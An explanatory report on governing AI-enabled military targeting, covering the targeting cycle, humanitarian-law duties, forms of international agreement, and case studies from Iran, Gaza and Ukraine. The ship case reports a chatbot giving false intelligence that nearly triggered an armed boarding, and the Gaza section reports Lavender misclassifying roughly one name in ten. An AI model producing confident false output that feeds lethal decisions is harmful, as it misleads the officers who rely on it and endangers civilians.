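# Governing AI in military targeting: what an international framework would need to contain

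## What is AI-enabled targeting, and what would a framework govern?

AI-enabled targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to find, identify, rank or propose military targets, or to plan attacks on them. The term covers both software that advises an officer and weapons that strike on their own. Armed forces already use it. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the American Maven Smart System helped to generate and prioritise targets, according to a commentator in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet. States have agreed on few rules specific to AI-enabled targeting. An international framework would be a set of commitments, between two rivals or among many states, about how they build, check and use such systems and what they do when one goes wrong.

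### The targeting cycle

A planned strike comes near the end of a long staff process called the targeting cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six steps. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several countries' doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the order is looser than either version suggests, because staffs go back a step or run two at once.

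A hypothetical case shows where AI is used in targeting. An army is taking rocket fire at a river crossing. The enemy may be storing the rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a nearby town, across the road from a bakery.

The cycle starts with the commander's objective, which here is to stop the rocket fire within ten days. AI contributes least at this step. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting operational aims more an aspiration than a reality so far, though wargames that run on AI may influence those aims indirectly.

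The next stage is target development, where AI contributes most. Analysts have far more satellite images, drone video, phone signals and old reports than they can review. Software can combine these sources on one map and timeline, showing that the same three lorries visit the warehouse at night and appear near launch sites in the morning. An object-recognition model trained on labelled pictures can mark the shapes on the loading dock as probable rocket crates. A ranking model can then put the warehouse fourth on a list of sixty candidates. Similar techniques can nominate a man as a target because the pattern of his daily life resembles that of others already under suspicion.

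Under the Air Force's doctrine, people then check the target twice. Intelligence agencies vet it by verifying the information behind it, and the staff validates it by asking whether it still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. The warehouse then goes onto the main target list, onto a restricted list of targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, or onto the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as schools and hospitals.

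The third step is to match a weapon to the target. Software can calculate what a given bomb would do to the warehouse and how much of the blast would reach the bakery. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict.

At the fourth step, the commander approves all or part of the list, and the staff assigns aircraft to the targets, perhaps using software to find the most efficient allocation. When governments promise that a human decides, they usually mean this approval. But the commander is choosing from sixty candidates that the software has already sorted, and will probably never see the ones it left out.

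Then the crew plans and flies the mission. They check the coordinates, while software tracks the lorries and can send an alert if they drive away. If a queue forms outside the bakery, somebody has to notice it and call off the strike.

Finally, the staff assesses the damage. AI can compare images from before and after the strike and help draft the report. If the software logs "rocket store destroyed" when the building held furniture, analysts can end up using the false entry as evidence when they look for the next warehouse. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in war, warned of errors spreading in this way in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. Where several systems feed one decision, it said, an error in one can cascade through the whole process.

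### Software that advises and weapons that attack

Everything in the warehouse case so far is decision support. A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI (some classifications include landmines). It operates only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can be used at every step.

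Suppose the recognition model confuses the bakery with the warehouse. In a decision-support system, the error appears on a screen and kills people if an officer believes it and acts on it. An autonomous drone running the same model flies into the bakery. Safety therefore depends, in the decision-support system, on whether the officer can challenge the output and has the time and information to do so, and in the drone, almost entirely on the limits its users set before launch.

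The ICRC makes separate recommendations for autonomous weapons and decision-support tools. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot understand, predict or explain. For the rest, it wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. For decision support, it recommends interfaces that let users question an output, data that represent the civilians living in the area, realistic testing, training, and a prior decision about whether the task suits such a tool.

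So a rule for autonomous weapons can completely miss decision-support systems, and vice versa. A treaty that banned weapons from selecting targets without human involvement would not cover the warehouse list as long as an officer pressed "approve" at the end, even an officer who approved everything. Rules about interfaces and training for reviewers would not affect a drone that has no reviewer. Diplomacy has so far concentrated on the weapons. The mandate of the expert group in Geneva covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which its members are still negotiating how to define, and Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to decision support in targeting. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, trace the neglect to an assumption that these systems are benign because they merely augment human decisions. They reject this assumption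 because the systems already help identify, select and nominate targets.

The labels do not always show where the boundary lies. The same American Patriot air-defence system can change category with a setting. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at a target that the system has detected and selected, while in automatic mode the system fires by itself. A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026 is harder to classify. Outlook India (2026), drawing on an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported that human operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software on board then appeared to pick the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. If this account is right, a person chose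 the petrol station and a program chose the tanks, so it is not obvious who or what selected the target.

One option is to define the subject by what a system does. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose closer oversight for any military system that meets two tests. The system must depend on machine learning, with the failures peculiar to that technology, such as getting worse in unfamiliar terrain. The machine learning must also contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with or without a human overseer. Both the warehouse software and the drone would qualify. But the same tests could cover a great deal of ordinary intelligence software, and states that already resist rules on a narrow class of weapons are unlikely to welcome rules on a wide one. Enforcement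 would also be difficult because, as the commentator in War on the Rocks notes, a judgment that forms part of a process is much harder to regulate than a physical weapon. Still, a framework that left out decision support would leave out most of the targeting cycle, so the definition of AI-enabled targeting has to apply regardless of who or what makes the final decision.

### The duties that already apply

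International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs AI-enabled targeting, although it does not mention AI. Its main targeting duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The duty of distinction is to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military ones and to attack only the military ones. The warehouse is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warehouse that the enemy emptied last week may well fail that test. If there is doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, attackers must presume that it still does. A recognition model typically gives its answer as a percentage, but the Protocol doesn't define doubt that way, so somebody has to decide whether a score of 80% leaves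 too much doubt to attack.

Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule bars an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people will be in a building, but it cannot settle whether the expected harm to them is excessive, because the law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

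Precaution is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that minimize civilian harm, call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Attacking in the small hours normally endangers fewer civilians, but bakers work at night, and a model trained on the habits of the whole district could easily miss that.

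All these duties fall on people and on the states or armed groups for which they fight. The ICRC holds that the law binds the people who use a system, not the system itself, so whoever plans, decides upon or executes an attack must judge whether it is lawful and answer for that judgment. The Protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff as well as commanders. In practice, responsibility can be hard to trace because designers, analysts and commanders all contribute to an outcome, and Blanchard and Bruun expect it to be difficult to reconstruct why a system made a particular recommendation.

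Lawyers have not settled how far those people may rely on a machine. The law does not forbid them to use tools, and good ones can help them comply. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC suggests software that recognises protective emblems or tracks where civilians are. But it is an open question whether an officer who reads a ranking and finds it plausible has done "everything feasible to verify" the target. Law is also only part of the decision, because a lawful strike on the warehouse might still wreck ceasefire talks. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, British doctrine has a legal adviser answer whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser answer whether they should.

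A further duty applies long before any attack. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the weapons review. Autonomous weapons plainly need one. For decision support the position is less clear: the ICRC holds that the duty extends to AI that influences how forces use their weapons, as a "method" of warfare, but Blanchard and Bruun note that states have yet to address the point systematically. (Software that changes after its review is a further problem, which belongs with human oversight.)

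The Article 36 duty also does not bind every state by treaty. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025, but the United States and Iran signed without ratifying, and Israel and India never signed. Distinction, proportionality and precaution still bind these states as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept through consistent practice. Whether customary law also requires weapons reviews is disputed. The United States requires reviews of autonomous weapons under its own directive, which it can change at will. A framework that required all states to carry out Article 36 reviews would therefore create a new obligation for several of the states that matter most.

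### What form an agreement could take

The lightest form of agreement is a leaders' statement, in which two or more heads of government announce a shared position. They can agree on one in an afternoon, but it may contain little and lapse with the next election. A political declaration is a longer text that governments endorse without binding themselves legally. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. For example, two states might notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems, or open an incident channel, an agreed line for warnings and questions.

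Technical standards specify how to do something, such as how to test a recognition model or what a test report must contain. Military alliances routinely rely on them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is a shared manual for the targeting cycle, and a separate standardisation agreement records the members' consent to use it. Rivals are unlikely to adopt a common targeting manual, but they might accept a common format for reporting tests. Finally, a treaty legally binds the states that join it and usually takes the longest.

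States can negotiate the content of an agreement before deciding its legal form. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on these weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, so its members can draft rules before knowing whether the rules will be binding.

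An agreement may be bilateral, between two states, or multilateral, among many. Agreement is harder to reach among many states. The Geneva talks are held under the CCW, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can be enough to stop a text. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Two rivals can move faster and fit their agreement to the danger that worries them, usually that one side will misread a strike as the start of something larger. But a bilateral agreement doesn't bind other states, and targeting software spreads more easily than missiles do. A bilateral agreement therefore suits a channel for handling incidents between two states, while a multilateral one suits a rule on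 protecting hospitals from faulty data, which becomes more useful as more states adopt it.

### Designing it in advance

Governments design a deliberate framework before an incident forces them to improvise. (The U.S. Air Force uses the word differently: "deliberate targeting" is for targets that planners have time to schedule, and "dynamic targeting" is for those that turn up too late.) The commentator in War on the Rocks urges allied governments to agree now which judgments should remain human, before the systems are fully integrated. The argument for acting early is stronger between rivals. Suppose that the warehouse held no rockets and that the strike killed military advisers from a third country, a nuclear power. Its leaders would have hours to work out whether the strike resulted from a software error or a decision to attack them. If the two governments had never agreed whom to call,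 what to disclose or what evidence to keep, they would have to settle all of this within those hours, when they had every reason to distrust each other.

Early rules can also be wrong ones, since the technology is moving quickly. That is a reason to write them about tasks and duties, which change slowly, and to leave particular models out. A framework of this kind would have four components:

- Leader briefings would tell those in charge, before they rely on a system, how it fails, how often, under what conditions and with what consequences.
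- Data rules would set out what information may feed a targeting system, how recent it must be and who has to correct it, no-strike lists included.
- Oversight standards would specify the authority, information, time and skill that a person needs in order to judge, change or stop what a system proposes or does.
- Crisis mechanisms would give states an agreed way to warn and question each other, and to hold back, when an AI error looks like an attack.

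## What has gone wrong with AI-enabled targeting so far?

Those components should address failures that have actually happened, but the public record of them is thin. Most of it comes from journalists citing anonymous officials, and governments have confirmed little. Some commentators have also blamed AI for the kind of error that armed forces made long before they had it. So in each case it matters who the sources are, how many there are, and whether any evidence shows that the software itself was wrong.

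### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces came close to acting on it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18.

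The false report began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst didn't catch the mistake, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it.

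The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers are more likely to assume that somebody has already checked an answer when it appears in official format than when it appears in a chat window. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to relying on official-looking documents. Those who received the report apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced its central finding.

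The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes an interception planned on the basis of an analyst's report. Armed personnel had prepared to board the ship and military aircraft had taken off. Just before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its commercial voyage.

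All of this rests on CNN's anonymous sources, and they do not all vouch for every part. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a long extract from the CNN article. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Ynet's retelling attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four, which is more than CNN wrote. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators later asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter relied on the press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI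 failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The account is detailed and nobody has publicly denied it, but it comes from a single newsroom.

CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones. It matters more why officials took a second look when they did. If a routine check before any boarding caught the error, the military had a safeguard that worked, though alarmingly late, but it was just lucky if they looked again only because one officer happened to feel uneasy.

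Accounts also differ on whose mistake it was. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says an analyst misidentified the material, while CNN says the chatbot did. Both descriptions seem fair, because the software produced a false statement and a person whose job was to verify it passed it on. The cause of the chatbot's error is less clear. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning that the chatbot may have made something up, but it may instead have misread an ambiguous manifest entry that could have misled a careful human too. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the manifest and the chatbot's answer.

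One of CNN's sources said that such hallucinations were not isolated in the intelligence community. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian rendering of the CNN article, some older officials complained that AI had put analysts under pressure to write and circulate reports faster, and several sources thought that younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes the memo behind the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every classification level. The article also reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output.

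As far as has been reported, the analyst asked a general-purpose chatbot a question, and its answer became the basis for an armed operation against a merchant ship belonging to a nuclear power. A framework limited to software bought and labelled for targeting would not cover this case. Washington and Beijing held talks on AI soon after the story broke. If they had had a working incident channel in the spring, the Americans could at least have asked about the cargo.

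### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is military planning and targeting software made by the American company Palantir. The version that US forces used against Iran had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, built into it. Maven combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence and presents the result to planners and commanders. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, it could dramatically shorten work traditionally done by human analysts.

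According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, American forces struck more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate measures how fast the forces struck, not how fast anyone decided to strike. Staffs would have approved many of the targets before the first missile flew, and some approvals may have taken weeks.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helped personnel process vast amounts of information quickly while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing published contradicts this, but the claim is not very informative because the military has not said how many of the 1,000 targets Maven proposed, how many proposals people rejected, or how long anyone spent on each. An officer would have final authority whether they studied every file for an hour or approved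 a page of them at once.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. NDTV reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck its compound and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two other counts, at least 168 children and 14 teachers according to Iranian state media, and 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International.

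The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In satellite images from 2013, the two were still one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

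At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a separate system not connected to the main database, where the note stayed for seven years. It is less clear what the targeting staff looked at instead. NDTV cites a June *New York Times* report that they used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image of the football pitch, since seven-year-old imagery would date from 2019. Either the staff had a poor picture, the reported age is wrong, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it.

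The most damaging claim came from CNN, which reported in July that the Pentagon's own software for developing targets carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for expediency, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds from the same CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was over ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones until last. That order makes some sense because missile launchers move, but a building's use can change completely while its coordinates stay the same.

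Cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten members to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. More than two dozen current and former officials spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for a longer reconstruction published in September. According to NDTV's summary, they blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed timetable for finalising targets, the cuts to civilian protection and an overreliance on AI.

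The evidence for a specific AI error in the Minab school strike is much weaker than press coverage suggests. Less than four weeks after the strike, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Later headlines referred to an AI "kill chain". Maven was in use, and the site's record was wrong, but The New Indian Express, despite its own headline, concedes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. No published finding shows that Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or misread an image of it. If the software did flag stale records, as CNN's sources say, it worked in that respect and people overrode it.

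AI could still have contributed in less direct ways. Officials told Bloomberg that staff relied on it too heavily, and a wrong record may look more trustworthy when it appears on a modern screen among a thousand others. MARS, one of the two databases that held the old intelligence, is an AI-powered platform, though nobody has said that its AI features caused the problem. AI might also have caught the error. Image-recognition software is well suited to comparing satellite images from different years and flagging a new football pitch, but there is no sign that anyone used it to check the list.

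Outdated records and unheeded warnings can lead to a strike on the wrong building even when no AI is involved. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that officers had used a flawed method to locate the intended target, a military supply office. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the location told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

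AI increases the number of targets a military can strike. Suppose that one in every thousand target records describes a site that is actually a school. An air force that can prepare 50 targets a week will hit a school about once every five months, and may learn from one mistake before it makes the next. An air force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day should expect to hit a school on the first day, unless its checking has sped up as much as its targeting.

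The Pentagon could settle some of this. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the results have not been released. Citing CNN, the article also reports that the military delayed its review of the intelligence. A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

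### Lavender and the Gospel

Many of the same questions had come up earlier in Gaza, where Israel used AI-enabled targeting on a large scale after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Two systems became well known. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marked people.

The army had been proud of how many targets the Gospel produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

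Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine. By their account, the system learned the features of known militants, such as frequent changes of phone, and then looked for them in the rest of the population. It gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found the system was correct about 90% of the time, and from then on let officers treat its output almost as an order.

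One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants even by the army's own standard. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. The army's standard was itself loose. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil-defence workers. The officers also said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and often struck the men at home with their families because they were easier to find there.

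The army rejected this description. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

Later reporting has made the denial harder to accept in full. Within days, *The Guardian* found a recording of a 2023 talk in which the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from its known ones, but stressed that people made the decisions. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order from the first day of the war allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, which closely matches what Abraham's sources had said. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules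 after the attack and maintained that it followed the law. In August 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published figures from a classified Israeli database. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, when the Gaza health authorities counted about 53,000 total deaths. The army called the published figures incorrect.

Those totals cannot show what Lavender did because they cover every kind of attack. An army that accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter will kill a great many civilians even if its software never makes a mistake. Nobody has published a list of strikes that traces particular deaths to a wrong score. The officers' testimony supports a narrower but still serious claim, that the army knew roughly how often the system was wrong and decided to use it with almost no checking.

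### A drone at a petrol station

In Gaza, a person still reviewed the recommendation before the bombing, if only for 20 seconds. When a Russian drone hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, software may have made the final choice of target. If Outlook India's account is right, operators sent the drone to the station and its onboard software picked out the station's tanks.

Armed forces build drones this way because jamming often cuts the link to the operator in the last part of a flight, and software that can finish the attack alone makes the jamming useless. But this design also means an operator who sees a family pull up at the pump may be unable to stop the attack. It is unclear whether the operators in Zaporizhzhia still had a link, or whether they would have wanted to use it.

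It is also far from clear that any software failed. If the operators wanted to destroy a petrol station and the drone found the part most likely to explode, the system did what its makers intended. A more accurate model would only have hit the tanks more reliably. In that case, the wrong was the decision to attack a place full of civilians, which international humanitarian law already covers. If the operators had instead meant to hit a military vehicle nearby and the software selected the tanks, the software would have failed. The wreckage alone is unlikely to show which happened.

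### Where each case failed

A targeting process can fail because the data are flawed, the model misinterprets them, the human check fails, the tempo leaves no time for checking, or someone has the right information but it does not reach the person deciding.

| Case | Where it failed | Error by software | Error by people | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Model, human check, communication | The chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to anonymous sources | The analyst passed the answer on without catching the mistake | The real cargo, the type of chatbot, the reason for the late check |
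| Minab school | Data, human check, tempo, communication | None established | Officials left the record out of date, and commanders reportedly set warnings aside | Whether Maven proposed or ranked the school |
| Lavender in Gaza | Data, model, human check, tempo | About one name in ten wrong, according to officers; the army denies having such a system | Officers spent seconds on each name, and the army permitted it | How many people died because of a wrong score |
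| Zaporizhzhia petrol station | Possibly only the human decision | None established | Operators directed the weapon at a civilian site | Whether software chose the tanks, and whether anyone could have stopped it |

The column for software errors has the fewest entries, and neither error in it has been officially confirmed. The models could still be unreliable, since outsiders can see a bombed school in satellite images but can't detect a wrong classification inside a secret system. Even so, a framework concerned only with better models would have little effect on the cases known so far. A perfect chatbot would have prevented the alarm over the ship, but a perfect language model in Maven, working from the same database, might well have left the school on the list.

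Human checks failed in three different ways. The analyst in the ship case seems to have trusted the machine too much, which is consistent with the automation bias measured in experiments. The Israeli officers knew their system made mistakes, but their orders gave them little reason to look for errors. The commanders in the Minab case reportedly went ahead despite a warning on the system's display. Training people to be more sceptical of AI would help the analyst but not the commanders, who needed either more time or a rule that no target with an expired record could go forward.

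The pace of targeting made the other failures worse in both Minab and Gaza. Political and military leaders, not the software, set that pace by deciding how many targets they wanted and how soon. AI made it possible to meet that demand, at least nominally, because it speeds up finding targets far more than checking them. Leaders could have chosen a slower pace with the same tools, but it is fair to doubt that they will in future, since armed forces buy these systems mainly for the promised speed.

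The communication failures look the easiest to fix. The receiving commanders would have had good reason to question the ship report if they had read in its first line that a chatbot identified the cargo. The Minab school might have come off the list if the 2019 note had reached the main database. Both fixes would have been possible years ago without a scientific advance or a treaty. They were not made, which suggests that the obstacle was a lack of interest or staff more than a lack of technology.

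No one can work out from these cases how often AI-enabled targeting fails compared with targeting by people alone. That comparison would require the number of targets the systems proposed, the number that were wrong, and the same two figures for staffs working without them. Only armed forces could compile these figures, and none has published them. The known cases are also an unusual sample, because they came to light when children died, a rival power was involved, or insiders were troubled enough to talk. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse, by contrast, would probably be recorded as a success.

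## What have multilateral initiatives already agreed?

States have produced four sets of texts relevant to AI-enabled targeting: a political declaration led by the United States, the documents of the REAIM summits, two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, and a set of "elements" for an instrument on autonomous weapons, which the CCW parties agreed in September 2026. None is legally binding. The first three are broad enough to include decision-support systems but have little detail. The CCW elements are more detailed, but they concern autonomous weapons. Such weapons had no reported role in three of the four failures described above, and their role in the fourth, the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, is disputed.

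### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and that November it issued a revised version for other governments to endorse. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Israel, but not China or Russia.

The State Department presented the Declaration as covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. Several of its ten measures would matter to a targeting staff. Senior officials should oversee "high-consequence" applications, including weapons. States should take steps to minimise unintended bias, and their defence personnel should be able to audit a system's data sources and methods. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and armed forces should test it for those uses. People who use a system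 or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Armed forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Some of the Declaration's measures closely fit the known failures. A general-purpose chatbot has no well-defined use, so an analyst who asks one about a ship's cargo is probably using it in a way the military hasn't tested. The measure on data would have done less to protect the school in Minab. American staff were able to audit the record, and one analyst had in effect done so in 2019, but the Declaration doesn't require anyone to correct the errors an audit finds or to keep an uncorrected site off a target list. Endorsers also judge their own compliance and don't have to report on it. The United States and Israel both endorsed the Declaration, but outsiders cannot tell whether the staffs that used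 Maven and Lavender followed any of it.

Endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to put the measures into practice. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, a summer 2026 overview of the diplomacy, the United States, which ran the process, has since suspended its efforts on the Declaration, although the Declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states. The existing endorsements still stand.

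### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands began the REAIM summits to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. According to Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026), the first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the second in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The summits are open to every state except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine.

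Each summit ended with a non-binding document for governments to endorse. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the "call to action" in The Hague. About 60 also backed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul, but China did not. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, by Reuters' count. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* notes that the United States and China both refused. Some attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign anything. The drop in signatures shows how easily governments can abandon a voluntary commitment, but given that tension, it doesn't show that some 25 of them changed their minds about military AI.

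The documents became slightly more concrete as the number of signatories fell. Under the Seoul blueprint, people stay responsible and accountable, keep "appropriate" involvement in the use of force, and should be able to understand and trace a system's outputs. The A Coruña declaration has 20 principles and encourages risk assessments, robust testing, clear chains of command and, where security allows, the exchange of information about national oversight. Neither document contains a threshold or procedure that a planner could apply to a particular target.

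The summits also have an expert commission, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which published a nonbinding guidance report, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025. HCSS, the Dutch think tank that supports the commission, describes the report in *GC REAIM Regional Meeting The Hague, The Netherlands* as offering recommendations and a framework for making global governance of military AI permanent.

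In June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security suggests that the organisers could use the Nairobi summit to give countries of the global south more access to the people who develop the technology. That access would help governments that will buy targeting software from abroad and may not know which test results to demand from the seller.

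### The General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on military AI are recommendations, but all UN members can vote on them, so the votes are a fair guide to where states stand. The first, 79/239, went through the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, in autumn 2024. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records 165 votes in favour and only two against, from Russia and North Korea. The resolution encouraged states to address risks such as miscalculation and escalation. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect their views, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, so decision support was within its scope. The Secretary-General's report, which followed in June 2025, was meant to summarise submissions, including the ICRC's, and list existing proposals, and it created no rules.

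Resolution 80/58, of December 2025, asked states to meet in Geneva for three days to discuss the report. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 167 states voted for it, but the United States and Israel now joined Russia, North Korea and Burundi in voting against. Just Security reports that the United States argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty.

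UN members met from June 15 to 17, 2026, to discuss AI in the military domain. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts described how armed forces were using AI, including Maven in Iran. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgment. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of these proposals, but largely agreed to continue discussions.

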